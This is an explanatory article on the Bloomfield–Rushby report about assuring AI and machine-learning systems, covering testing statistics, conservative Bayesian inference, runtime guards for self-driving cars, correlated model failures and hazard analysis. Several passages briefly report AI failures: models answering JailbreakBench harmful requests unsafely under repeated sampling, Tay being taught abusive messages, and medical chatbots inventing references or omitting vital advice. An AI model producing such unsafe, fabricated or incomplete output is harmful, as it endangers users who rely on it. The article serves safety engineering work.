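# "Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective": the Bloomfield–Rushby report

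## The report and its case against relying on tests

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* is a technical report by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, specialists in software whose failure can kill people, such as flight controls and nuclear reactor shutdown systems. They published it in July 2024 and an enlarged version in June 2025. They examine whether the methods that justify trust in such software also work for artificial intelligence (AI), especially machine learning, where a system learns its behaviour from training examples instead of having it specified by engineers. They conclude that nobody understands the inside of a trained network well enough to apply those methods to it. Where failure must be very rare, they would trust the AI as little as possible and rely on simpler components around it for safety.

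### Authors and versions

Bloomfield is professor of system and software dependability at City St George's, University of London, and headed its Centre for Software Reliability from 2003 to 2011. According to his staff page, he previously worked on nuclear control systems for the British electricity utility, and he spends most of his time at Adelard, the safety consultancy he founded in 1987. Peter Bishop, who shares the chair with him, is Adelard's chief scientist, according to the university. Much of the statistics in the report comes from people who work or worked at the Centre, including Bishop. Rushby is in the Computer Science Laboratory of SRI International, a research institute in Menlo Park, California. The US Air Force and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research funder, paid for the report through a DARPA programme called ANSR.

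In the July 2024 abstract, Bloomfield and Rushby required "near-complete" understanding of how critical components behave. In the June 2025 abstract, they asked for "thorough" understanding and extended the requirement to how the components interact, although "near-complete" still appears in the body of the text. The 2025 version, the third, is 50% longer than the 2024 one and adds material on resilience and on system failures, which arise when parts that each work as intended interact in an unexpected way. "Thorough" is easier to defend, since few engineers would claim near-complete understanding of a modern flight computer. In the authors' view, machine learning fails both standards.

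### Faults, errors and failures

Dependability covers safety, security, reliability and similar properties of a system. Assurance is the process of justifying a claim that a system will fail harmfully no more often than a stated bound. A hazard is a circumstance with an unacceptable risk of leading to harm.

Engineers in this field also distinguish between "fault", "error" and "failure", which ordinary speech treats as synonyms. A fault is a cause, such as a mistaken line of code. An error is the wrong internal state that the fault produces, and a failure is the resulting departure from required behaviour. A fault can remain in a program for decades without effect because no input ever reaches it.

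Bloomfield and Rushby describe a system as being in one of four states: OK, error, safe failure or unsafe failure. When an input activates a fault, the system moves from OK to error, and it may then recover or fail. If a train loses its signal, for example, braking to a halt is a safe failure and running on is an unsafe one.

Bloomfield and Rushby draw three strategies from this picture. Fault avoidance means finding and removing faults before operation, so that the system never leaves the OK state. Fault tolerance accepts that some faults remain and catches the error before it becomes a failure, for instance by switching to a second component. Failure management steers the remaining failures towards the safe state and, when that does not work, relies on resilience to limit the damage and recover. How much each strategy can contribute depends on the system. Aviation relies heavily on fault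 avoidance because an aircraft at cruising height cannot stop. Avoidance is mostly impractical for machine learning, because nobody can read through a network's weights and pick out the faults, so these systems have to rely more on fault tolerance and failure management.

### How engineers justify trust in conventional systems

The classical process starts from hazards. If fire is a hazard, engineers first try to remove the fuel and the sources of ignition. If they cannot, they add a fire suppression system and then have to consider what happens when it fails. They keep the parts that deal with hazards separate from the parts that do the everyday work, so that only a small portion needs the highest assurance. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that hazard analysis is inexact even at its best.

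Several rounds of this produce requirements, which state what the system must bring about in the world around it. A specification then describes how the system will behave to meet them and sets out an architecture that stops a fault in one component from spreading to others. Programmers often discover new hazards while implementing the specification, which sends the process back to the beginning.

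Showing that the requirements really do make the system safe in its surroundings is validation, and it depends on assumptions about those surroundings that are easy to get wrong. Verification, which in principle allows perfect accuracy, consists of three tasks:

- Intent: show that the specification is correct and complete with respect to the requirements.
- Correctness: show that the implementation is correct and complete with respect to the specification.
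- Innocuity: show that anything in the implementation that does not derive from the requirements has no unacceptable effect. A program that needs only trigonometric functions may install an entire mathematics library, and somebody has to show that the rest of it is harmless.

Engineers set out their reasons for confidence in a system in an assurance case, a structured argument supported by evidence. Verification checks software against its requirements, so it can miss errors in the requirements themselves. On his SRI web page, Rushby traces the Boeing 737 MAX's two fatal crashes to the conception and design of MCAS, a feature that pushed the nose down on the reading of a single sensor. As far as anyone knew when he wrote, the software did exactly what its faulty requirements specified.

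A neural network breaks the chain earlier. Its developers have only pictures of pedestrians, not a specification of what a pedestrian looks like, so they have no standard for checking the millions or billions of weights that training produced. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a spectrum of responses. At one end, the dependability perspective gives the AI little or no credit in the safety argument and rests assurance on the components around it. The trustworthiness perspective, at the other end, seeks assurance for the AI itself through training, testing and built-in safeguards, and at the extreme claims full credit for it. Bloomfield and Rushby work near the dependability end and invite others to study the rest. Most real systems fall somewhere between. In a self-driving car, for example, a guard, meaning a component that checks the AI and steps in when a check fails, needs the positions of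 other vehicles, and finding them generally takes machine learning.

### The arithmetic of testing

The objection to relying on tests is quantitative, although the press and the public usually say after a major failure that the makers did not test enough. In commercial aviation, a catastrophic failure must be so unlikely that nobody expects one during the operational life of all aircraft of a type. That life amounts to some 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights averaging 90 minutes, which gives a target of about 10⁻⁹ critical failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, calculated that at this rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have roughly a one in ten chance of at least one such failure. Because an aircraft carries many critical systems, the target is not excessive.

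How much testing would demonstrate it? Suppose that a system fails at a constant but unknown rate of λ per hour, and that before testing an assessor treats every value of λ as equally likely (a flat prior). A system with rate λ survives n hours with probability e^(−λn). After n hours without failure, Bayes' rule gives λ the probability density n·e^(−λn), which favours low rates. The chance of surviving m more hours is the average of e^(−λm) over that density:

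∫₀^∞ e^(−λm) · n·e^(−λn) dλ = n / (n + m)

When m equals n, the probability is one half, so a billion failure-free hours give only even odds of another billion without failure. A billion hours of testing would take about 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running day and night. Even odds are also too low for an aircraft to be considered safe. By the same formula, 99% confidence in the next billion hours would require 99 billion failure-free hours of testing.

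Fixing each fault as it appears does not solve the problem. Littlewood and Strigini tracked a command and control system through 130 failures. After 40 failures, the total running time was 22 times the mean time to failure the system had reached by then. After 130, it was 70 times. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. In data that Littlewood and Strigini cite on large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

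Test hours also count as evidence only under certain conditions. Littlewood and Strigini require test inputs that statistically represent operational use, and warn that reliability in one environment is weak evidence of reliability in another. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, adds that the simple calculation assumes an accurate way of judging whether each output was a failure (an "oracle"), independent trials, and a fixed configuration. A set of deliberately hard cases may be excellent for finding faults without showing how often those faults will cause failures in use.

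Human drivers in the United States cause a little over ten deaths per billion miles. A target for self-driving cars of one death per billion miles, at an average of 30 mph, is equivalent to 3×10⁻⁸ deaths per hour. Bloomfield and Rushby round this to 10⁻⁷, which is more than three times as high. Their 2024 text gave 4×10⁻⁷ at 25 mph, but the correct figure is 2.5×10⁻⁸. The error matters because at 3×10⁻⁸ the case against testing is weaker than for aircraft: 1,000 cars driving nonstop would cover the billion miles in under four years.

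But Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that the public would accept that target. They quote Herbert Diess, then head of Volkswagen, who said that a tenfold improvement "is nowhere near good enough" because even 320 deaths a year from driverless cars in Germany would be a disaster. If the cars must be 100 or 1,000 times safer than human drivers, the target falls to 3×10⁻⁹ or 3×10⁻¹⁰ per hour. These rates are comparable to those for aircraft, and testing for them with the same 1,000 cars would take decades or centuries.

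### What prior confidence adds

Aircraft enter service without 115,000 years of tests. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, this is possible because the engineering process gives confidence in the system before testing starts. A technique called Conservative Bayesian Inference (CBI) combines that confidence with the test results. The assessor only has to estimate the probability that the system has no faults, and CBI makes worst-case assumptions about everything else.

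Take 95% confidence that there are no faults, followed by n hours of clean testing. A fault-free system survives any length of time. A faulty one survives the n hours with some unknown probability x, and so survives 11n hours with probability x¹¹. The chance of a further 10n clean hours, given the first n, is then

(0.95 + 0.05x¹¹) / (0.95 + 0.05x)

Nobody knows x, so the assessor takes the value that makes the fraction smallest. That is about 0.78, and the fraction is then 96.4%. The worst case is thus a faulty system good enough to pass the test about three times in four and bad enough to fail, nine times in ten, during the ten times longer period that follows. The same calculation for other starting points gives these guarantees:

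| Prior confidence of no faults | n more hours | 10n more hours | 100n more hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 98.7% | 96.4% | 95.3% |
| 90% | 97.4% | 92.7% | 90.5% |
| 50% | 82.8% | 59.6% | 51.6% |
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With a flat prior on the failure rate instead, the chances would be 50%, 9% and 1%.

The table shows that nearly all of the guarantee comes from the engineering and very little from the testing. Before any testing, an assessor who is 95% sure that a system has no faults can already claim at least a 95% chance that it will survive any period. The n failure-free hours raise the figure for the next 10n hours by 1.4 points. The factor of ten that Bloomfield and Rushby quote is not special, since extending the period to 100n hours lowers the figure by only about one point.

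This is a problem for machine learning, because a network's opaque weights may give an assessor no grounds for believing that it is free of faults. In that case the 0.95 becomes zero, the fraction reduces to x¹⁰, and its smallest value is zero. The problem is worse for many networks, because their developers already know that the networks misclassify some inputs.

CBI is also fragile where it applies. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, point out that one observed failure reduces the guarantee to zero in this simplest version. The failure rules out a fault-free system, and the assessor has said nothing about how bad a faulty one might be. To avoid this, an assessor needs further evidence that the system is very reliable even if imperfect. Salako and Muhammad also show that a cautious assessor with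 weak prior beliefs can need far more tests. Under an ordinary flat prior, 4,602 demands without failure support a 99% chance of handling the next 46 correctly. In one of their examples, an assessor who commits to only part of that prior and assumes the worst about the rest needs 46,861.

Rushby bases the 95% on aviation's record. He knows of no crash or serious incident caused by faulty software, as opposed to faulty requirements. Strigini (2025) is more doubtful. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, he told a workshop that expensive analyses supporting very low accident probabilities are "so often wrong", and that wickedness need not be the reason. If engineers tend to overrate their own assurance, the CBI result will contain the same error.

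### Entering service in stages

Even with a tenfold multiplier, a billion hours of service would require 100 million hours of testing. Bishop, Strigini and their colleague Andrey Povyakalo addressed this with a method they call bootstrapping. When the first aircraft enters service, assurance needs to cover only the fleet's initial period of operation, not its whole life. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, the few aircraft of the first year might fly a total of 10⁵ hours, which 10⁴ hours of testing are enough to support. If the year passes without failure, its hours become evidence for the next 10⁶, and so on until the fleet reaches 10⁹. Rushby had described the idea with Littlewood and Strigini in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014), using six-month periods and the example of the Airbus A320, a family that had by then made more than 62 million flights.

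Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving cars, rightly objects that early users bear more risk. A 96.4% guarantee for the first 10⁵ hours leaves up to a 3.6% chance of a failure during that time. That averages 3.6×10⁻⁷ per hour, which is 360 times the aircraft target. By the last stage, the average is at most 3.6×10⁻¹¹ per hour.

In the scheme's defence, an unchanged system is no more dangerous in its first year than in its tenth, even though less is known about it. A small first fleet also limits how many people a hidden fault can affect. This answers concerns about total harm better than concerns about fairness, because the first passengers still ride before anyone knows whether the engineers' 95% confidence was justified.

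Bootstrapping faces two further difficulties with self-driving cars. Rushby does not expect their record to be free of failures, which the simplest form of CBI requires. Manufacturers also keep changing the software and the places where the cars drive. Researchers are working on the second problem. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes methods for carrying evidence from before a change to after it, some of which rely on the assumption that the change was an improvement. In a numerical example in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), an assessor starts with 80% confidence and sees 200 failure-free scenarios in a new setting. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raises the resulting confidence from 84% to about 90%, after which the gain levels off at a limit set by the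 assessor's prior beliefs.

Bloomfield and Rushby grade assurance by the failure rate it can justify: weak at 10⁻³, modest at 10⁻⁶, strong at 10⁻⁹ and exceptional at 10⁻¹². Littlewood and Strigini mention a real system that needs the top grade, a processor for urban trains with a requirement of 10⁻¹² per hour.

### The same statistics applied to language models

Since 2025, several researchers have applied these methods to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses a deliberately simple method that runs prompts many times, treats each run as an independent trial, and extrapolates from the observed failures to sustained use. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) reports that running each prompt only once made some systems look more reliable than they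 were. On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests that models should refuse, repeated sampling gave a 90% probability that the model answered at least one request unsafely more than 98% of the time.

Zhao doubts the assumption that responses are independent. Earlier turns of a conversation shape later ones, and users share documents and servers, so 2,000 responses may carry far less information than 2,000 separate trials. The mix of tasks matters as much. In work that Zhao cites, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading comprehension test and 55.2% on another, so its estimated reliability depended heavily on the mix the assessor assumed. Zhao proposes making each claim for a stated group of users, task and version of the service.

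His illustration is a customer-support assistant that handles billing disputes. The operator accepts it only if, with 95% confidence, fewer than 2.5% of conversations end in a serious failure. If the trials were independent and the judging perfect, 119 conversations without a serious failure would be enough. This hypothetical threshold is 25 times laxer than what Bloomfield and Rushby call weak assurance, if the unit is a conversation. Reaching their weak grade would take about 3,000 such conversations, and the modest grade about three million. A popular chatbot can have three million conversations quickly, but it is harder to judge every one of them correctly before the developer changes the model.

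## Guarding AI with simpler components

When engineers cannot show in advance that a network will behave safely in every circumstance, they can use a guard to check its behaviour in the circumstances it encounters. This is called runtime verification. Most of the safety argument then depends on the guard, which can be simple enough to specify and verify with classical methods.

### How a guard works

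Any system that acts effectively on its surroundings needs a model of them, and Bloomfield and Rushby divide this world model in two. The local model records the current situation. For a self-driving car, that means the road layout, signs and signals, and the positions and likely intentions of other road users. The domain model describes how those things behave, including braking distances, tyre friction and human reaction times. A guarded car repeats four steps:

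1. The perception part interprets data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) and updates the local model.
2. The action part uses the domain model to predict how the scene will develop, and plans a manoeuvre.
3. The guard tests the plan against the local model, using a domain model written by engineers, to see whether it would break a safety property such as keeping clear of pedestrians.
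4. If the plan passes, it goes to the steering and brakes. If it fails, the guard overrides it with a safe action.

Jha, Rushby and Shankar (2020) point out in *Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems* that conventional software can check even a plan that only AI could have produced, provided the local model is accurate.

For some systems this condition is easy to meet. An unmanned aircraft may be safe as long as it stays inside a permitted block of airspace, called a geofence. A conventional navigation system supplies its position, and a conventional guidance system can steer it back. Since neither uses AI, engineers can gain strong assurance in this guard without trusting the AI that flies the aircraft. F3269-17, an industry guideline for unmanned aircraft, endorses the approach.

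This requirement is harder to meet for a self-driving car, because its local model generally comes from machine learning. If the local model omits a pedestrian, even a guard with perfect logic will approve a plan to drive through that person. Designers can sometimes avoid the problem by changing the task. For example, a driverless shuttle on an isolated track does not need sophisticated AI perception.

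### Perception and the Uber crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving car in Arizona struck and killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle. Investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed how the car's software had classified her:

| Seconds before impact | Sensor | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar | Vehicle |
| 5.2 | Lidar | Other |
| 4.2 | Lidar | Vehicle |
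| 3.8 to 2.7 | Lidar | Alternating between vehicle and other |
| 2.6 | Lidar | Bicycle |
| 1.5 | Lidar | Unknown |
| 1.2 | Lidar | Bicycle |

Jha and colleagues explain that each time the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It therefore never established where the pedestrian was going, although the sensors had detected her for more than five seconds. A guard that relied on the same local model would also have lacked this information. Bloomfield and Rushby call Uber's way of combining its sensors particularly poor and note that developers now use better ones, but nobody knows how to assure those either.

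Classifiers are also fragile. Alterations to an image that people cannot see can completely change a classifier's answer. Most work on these "adversarial examples" concerns deliberate attacks, but Jha and colleagues conclude more generally that for each image a network classifies correctly, it may misclassify several others that differ by only a few pixels.

### Why emergency braking is not enough

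The guard can avoid this problem by using its own simple sensors and no AI. Automatic emergency braking can work like this, with a radar and a few equations for stopping distance. US rules will require automatic emergency braking on all new cars and light trucks by September 2029. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, consider strong assurance feasible for narrow conditions such as forward collisions on highways below 80 mph.

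Braking does not cover enough hazards to be a driverless car's only protection. A US government study sorted 5.9 million accidents into 37 categories. In tests by the American Automobile Association, current braking systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at intersections. Driverless cars can also create hazards without crashing. San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency crews.

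False alarms and abrupt stops cause further problems. A radar may trigger full braking for an object that the main system was about to steer around, and the sudden stop may cause a rear-end collision. To prevent this, designers have to make the main system avoid safe manoeuvres that are likely to set off the brakes. Other driver-assistance functions can also conflict with the main system. In an example from Jha and colleagues, the car moves over to give a cyclist more room, and a lane-keeping guard steers it back towards the cyclist.

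There is still a reasonable case for simple guards. A car can get into danger in countless ways, but at the last second it can do little except brake or swerve, so the guard may not need to identify the cause. Someone still has to show that it will choose the right response each time. *Dual Stress* (2026) offers some evidence from simulation. It reran 85 scenarios that had ended in a collision, this time with full braking from the moment its runtime monitor raised an alarm. Braking prevented 82 of the collisions. The study had not yet run a control with the same braking at moments without an alarm, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from the monitor's timing. The alarm worked well when the vehicle handled differently from the controller's model of it, but corrupted sensor data was its main weakness.

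### Control, limitation and shutdown

Nuclear power plants put other layers of control before their crude last-resort protection. An operational control system runs the plant efficiently. If the plant drifts towards the edge of its safe range, a limitation system intervenes and keeps it running. If it leaves that range, a shutdown system stops it. Only the shutdown system has to meet the plant's dependability target. The limitation system reduces the number of expensive and disruptive shutdowns, making them rare.

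Bloomfield and Rushby propose the same defence in depth for self-driving cars. If the main AI classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it, the emergency backup, which cannot tell a box from a boulder, would brake hard at the last moment. A separate safety system, also using AI, could detect an unidentified obstruction earlier and change lanes.

This middle layer can be useful even if it fails on one demand in ten, which is far below even weak assurance. If the main system heads toward a hazard once in 100 hours and the middle layer resolves nine in ten of these cases, emergency braking falls to once in 1,000 hours. But the middle layer cannot prevent false alarms that come from the backup's own radar.

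The middle layer gives little protection if it depends on the main system's perception. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules promoted by the driver-assistance company Mobileye, checks a car's actions against the main system's model of its surroundings. If a pedestrian is missing from that model, both layers fail. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest separate perception for the safety system. This could be simpler than the main system's perception, detecting objects without classifying them and surrounding each with a safety margin. In the 2020 paper, Rushby and his co-authors were sceptical of a second AI perception system because it would be expensive and would probably receive less development and testing than the first.

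### The eight architectures

Bloomfield and Rushby combine these elements in eight ways. In the table, an action guard is a conventional program that checks plans against a local model built by AI. A backup guard is a conventional program with its own non-AI sensing.

| No. | What it adds | What remains unassured | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI perception and AI action, with no guard | Everything | Unassured |
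| 2 | A backup guard to 1 | The AI; interventions may be frequent and crude | Assured; suits a geofenced vehicle |
| 3 | An action guard to 1 | The local model, and therefore the guard | Not assurable |
| 4 | Both guards | The local model and the action guard | Assured by the backup, with fewer demands on it than in 2 |
| 5 | To 3, a second perception system with a separate local model for the guard | Both local models | Not assurable; no better than 3 unless something compares the models |
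| 6 | To 3, a second perception system that contributes to one shared local model | Strong assurance of the shared model | Weakly assured |
| 7 | A backup guard to 6 | Strong assurance of the shared model | Assured by the backup, with better grounds than in 4 for expecting few demands |
| 8 | To 7, several specialised backup guards and a detector that selects among them | Strong assurance of the shared model | Assured, with fewer false alarms and gentler interventions |

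Bloomfield and Rushby prefer architectures 4, 7 and 8, in ascending order of preference. All three rely on conventional backup guards for safety and improve on architecture 2 by making crude interventions rarer. In architecture 4, the action guard catches bad plans but misses whatever the perception system missed. In architecture 7, two different perception systems contribute to the local model, so an object that one misses may still appear in the model.

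Architecture 8 improves the backup itself. Carmakers already limit driverless operation to an operational design domain (ODD), such as motorways in daylight. A micro-ODD is a much narrower set of conditions, chosen to suit one guard. In dense traffic, the guard might use radar and emergency braking. On an open highway, it could look further ahead with cameras, interpret the images without AI, and reduce speed. Switching off guards that don't suit the conditions cuts false alarms, but it makes the detector that identifies those conditions critical, since an error could disable the guard the car needs. In their 2024 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby thought the detector would probably need machine learning. In the 2025 report, they consider it conceivable to build one without AI, or with AI simple enough to trust.

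"Assured" in the table applies only to hazards that the backup guards can detect and prevent. A geofence may cover the whole safety requirement for a drone. Nobody has yet shown that any set of AI-free guards covers the whole requirement for a car in city traffic, and Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that coverage would need careful justification. A car built to architecture 7 or 8 is only weakly assured against hazards its guards don't cover.

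### How independent are diverse systems?

Architectures 6 to 8 rely on diversity, in the hope that independently developed components will not fail together. If two systems each fail once in 10⁴ demands, and their failures are independent, both fail on the same demand once in 10⁸. But if one demand in 10⁵ is so difficult that both systems fail on it, the joint failure rate is at least 10⁻⁵, a thousand times higher. The pair still fails only about a tenth as often as either system alone, so diversity helps, but far less than it would if failures were independent.

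Testing cannot settle which figure applies. Showing with 95% confidence that the pair fails together no more than once in 10⁸ demands would take about 300 million demands without a joint failure. Tests may also miss difficult cases that are easy to find in hindsight. In San Francisco, a human-driven car struck a pedestrian and threw them under a Cruise robotaxi, which dragged them for several yards. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any test set would have included that event.

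Researchers can measure shared errors where failures are common. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Jaber and colleagues, 2026) compared a camera-only detector with a lidar-only detector on the same street scenes, which contained 187,544 labelled objects. The camera detector missed 53.6% of the objects and the lidar detector missed 39.8%. If these misses had been independent, 21% of the objects would have gone undetected by both, but 31% did. Among objects within 10 metres, 5.2% went undetected by both, compared with an expected 2.9%.

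These ratios, about 1.5 and 1.8, are small compared with a factor of a thousand, partly because the detectors' overall miss rates are so high. The two detectors cannot both miss more than 39.8% of objects, which is less than twice the figure expected if their failures were independent. Much larger ratios are possible only when failures are rare, and tests cannot measure rare failures.

AI-written software shows a larger effect. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers separately write the same missile-launch program and found that the programs often failed on the same inputs. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They took 48 AI-written programs that had passed a screening test and ran them on a million random inputs. On 429 of the inputs, at least two programs failed, compared with 115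 expected if failures were independent. Many of the programs made the same geometric mistake of computing the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them.

Majority voting among three programs still reduced the mean number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of that gain came from outvoting one bad program, which accounted for more than half of all failures. The worst trios failed 419 times because at least two of their programs shared faults.

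In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues tested 12 language models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five solutions raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, only 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, than on ordinary ones. This is a problem for guards, because a car most needs a second check in unusual situations.

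Whether better models would be more diverse remains an open question. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% for random choices. More accurate models agreed more often in their errors, even across companies. Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite in programming, where stronger models had more distinctive failures. The two results are not directly comparable, because the first study measured identical wrong answers and the second measured failures on the same test.

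Choosing models carefully helps somewhat. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, estimated how differently 38 models generate text by measuring how well their outputs compress together. They then compared the models' errors on ten other benchmarks, using a scale where zero is chance and one is the maximum. Shared error averaged 0.167 among the most similar pairs and 0.086 among the least similar, so choosing dissimilar models might halve it.

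How a designer combines the models also matters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4%. A guard that raised an alarm at any disagreement would miss errors on at most 1.6% of the questions, but it would also raise an alarm whenever a single weak model was wrong.

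This evidence counts against claiming a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ by multiplication, but it is a much weaker objection to a middle layer that only has to reduce how often a backup is needed.

### Safety performance indicators

The same checking technology can give early warning. A safety argument contains many lesser claims that support the critical ones. For example, the claim that a car will not hit pedestrians may rest on the claim that it keeps one metre away from them. A safety performance indicator (SPI) counts violations of a lesser claim and sets a threshold for concern. Too many violations by one car may indicate a dirty or faulty sensor, while too many across the fleet suggest a flaw in the design or the safety argument. UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous products, has extensive requirements for SPIs.

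Indicators are useful because they provide evidence before anybody is hurt. Peter Bishop's statistical model of aircraft fleets supports acting on such evidence. It shows that, under plausible assumptions, finding and repairing faults in service makes a fleet significantly safer over the long run, even if some repairs are imperfect.

### Perception based on prediction error

Bloomfield and Rushby hope, in the longer term, to make the local model itself easier to trust. Conventional perception works backwards from an image to the objects that caused it, but many scenes can produce the same image. Their alternative, predictive processing, starts from the local model and predicts the next sensor readings. A small difference between the predicted and actual readings leads to a small correction, while a large one, called a "surprise", goes to a slower process with more knowledge of the world.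 The idea resembles a Kalman filter extended to complex scenes. Kalman filters are a standard method in navigation for weighing a predicted position against a new measurement.

In an example from Jha and colleagues, a car is following a van on a motorway when the car's camera suddenly reports a bicycle. The slower process applies the rule that bicycles may not use the motorway and concludes that the camera has picked up a picture painted on the van. The process can also temporarily ignore a sensor, revise the local model, or move the car, for instance into the shade when the sun dazzles the cameras. Rushby (2021) suggested in *Model-Centered Assurance* that large prediction errors could also trigger SPIs.

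The method cannot detect an error that affects both predictions and sensors. If the system is blind to red cars, its sensors report none and its local model contains none, so it predicts none and no surprise occurs before the collision. Jha and colleagues propose looking for such blind spots in a few million miles of simulated driving. *A Safety Assurable Human-Inspired Perception Architecture* (2022) adds that ambiguity and novelty should also trigger the slower process.

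Evidence for the method is thin. The 2020 paper was purely conceptual, with neither mathematics nor a case study, and *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) treats predictive processing only as a possible way to argue that perception is accurate without near-perfect sensors. The most direct test is by Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025), in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*. They measured surprise as

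D_KL( q(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h) )

Here p is the system's prediction of its internal state z from its history h, q is its estimate after receiving the sensor data x, and D_KL measures how far the two distributions differ. When surprise was abnormally high, their program searched for a set of sensors that reduced the surprise, and ignored the others. In driving simulators, this preserved performance better than the alternatives when noise disabled up to five sensors. At least one sensor always remained intact. The researchers scored task rewards and safety costs but did not measure rates of rare failures.

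They also tested faulty sensors rather than unexpected events on the road, which can call for the opposite response. If a pedestrian steps out and only the lidar detects them, the lidar's reading is the surprising one, so a rule that favors the least surprising sensors may discard the only correct reading. Such disagreement is common. In Cao and colleagues' data, 31% of the objects were found by only one of the two detectors.

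## Hazards, from single-purpose systems to general-purpose AI

A guard can enforce only properties that someone has specified. When engineers know what a system is for, they can find these properties by asking how each of its outputs could cause harm. They have no such starting point for a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, because people will use it in ways its developers did not foresee.

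### Hazard analysis for a known function

Engineers often look for hazards with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) describes as a systematic examination of a process for problems that could endanger people or equipment. The participants combine each system output with guidewords such as "late", "wrong" and "absent". For a car's brake command, they ask what would happen if it came late, specified the wrong force or never came. They look for causes and safeguards for each dangerous combination.

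AI can cause kinds of harm that a brake command cannot, so Bloomfield and Rushby would add guidewords such as "is a lie", "is biased" and "is offensive". Here is how the longer list might apply to a system that gives patients medical advice:

| Guideword | Possible hazard | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Late | The system asks ten questions about chest pain before telling the patient to call an ambulance | A fixed rule that looks for emergency symptoms in the first message |
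| Wrong | It recommends a drug that reacts badly with one the patient already takes | A conventional database of drug interactions |
| Absent | It names the right treatment but leaves out a vital follow-up test | A checklist for the condition |
| Is a lie | It supports its advice with a clinical trial that never took place | A program that looks up every reference |
| Is biased | It takes the same pain less seriously in a woman than in a man | A second run with the patient's sex changed |
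| Is offensive | It insults the patient, who then stops seeking care | A filter on the wording |

The safeguard against bias, which Bloomfield and Rushby suggest, is to repeat a query with a different race or gender and compare the decisions. In medicine, a different decision is only a reason to look more closely, since a patient's sex sometimes rightly affects treatment.

Real failures fit these guidewords. *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards*, by the patient safety organisation ECRI, describes chatbots that invented body parts. One chatbot wrongly approved placing a surgical electrode over a patient's shoulder blade, which would have put the patient at risk of burns. According to the Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI’s list of health technology hazards for 2026*, ECRI deliberately tested only general chatbots, not products designed for health.

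"Absent" may be the most important guideword for medical advice, although missing advice is easy to overlook. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested AI systems on cases based on questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. Depending on the model, following the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, compared with 37% for doing nothing. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. This share may be too high, because the automatic grader often counted advice as missing if a model only implied it. But *IatroBench* (2026) also found more harm from omissions than from bad advice in all six models it tested. Of its 125 scores for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, 18 were for empty outputs, which a very simple guard could detect.

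In the tests by Wu and colleagues, four tools built for clinical use had the lowest error rates. This is consistent with the idea that a system is easier to make safe when its function is known, although the tools also had the advantage of retrieving reference material.

Microsoft missed a hazard of this kind when it released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in March 2016. Tay learned from its conversations, and users taught it to write racist and abusive messages. Microsoft withdrew it within a day. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this hazard foreseeable. Microsoft knew that Tay would talk to strangers in public and learn from them, so applying "is offensive" to its messages would have led its developers to ask what hostile users might teach it.

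Guidewords help only with the outputs and effects that the analysts consider. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) argues that hazard analysis is well suited to harms such as bias and loss of privacy, but warns that analysts set the system's boundaries before the analysis begins. Analysts of the medical system might consider the patient and the advice, but not what happens to a town's clinic when most of its patients consult a chatbot instead.

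### Outputs that conventional tools can check

Some results are hard to produce but easy to check. If a conventional tool can verify a result, it does not matter how the AI produced it, and the safety argument can rely on the tool. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, an AI writes a program and a verifier tries to prove it correct. If the proof fails, the verifier can sometimes construct a counterexample, which goes back to the AI with an instruction to try again.

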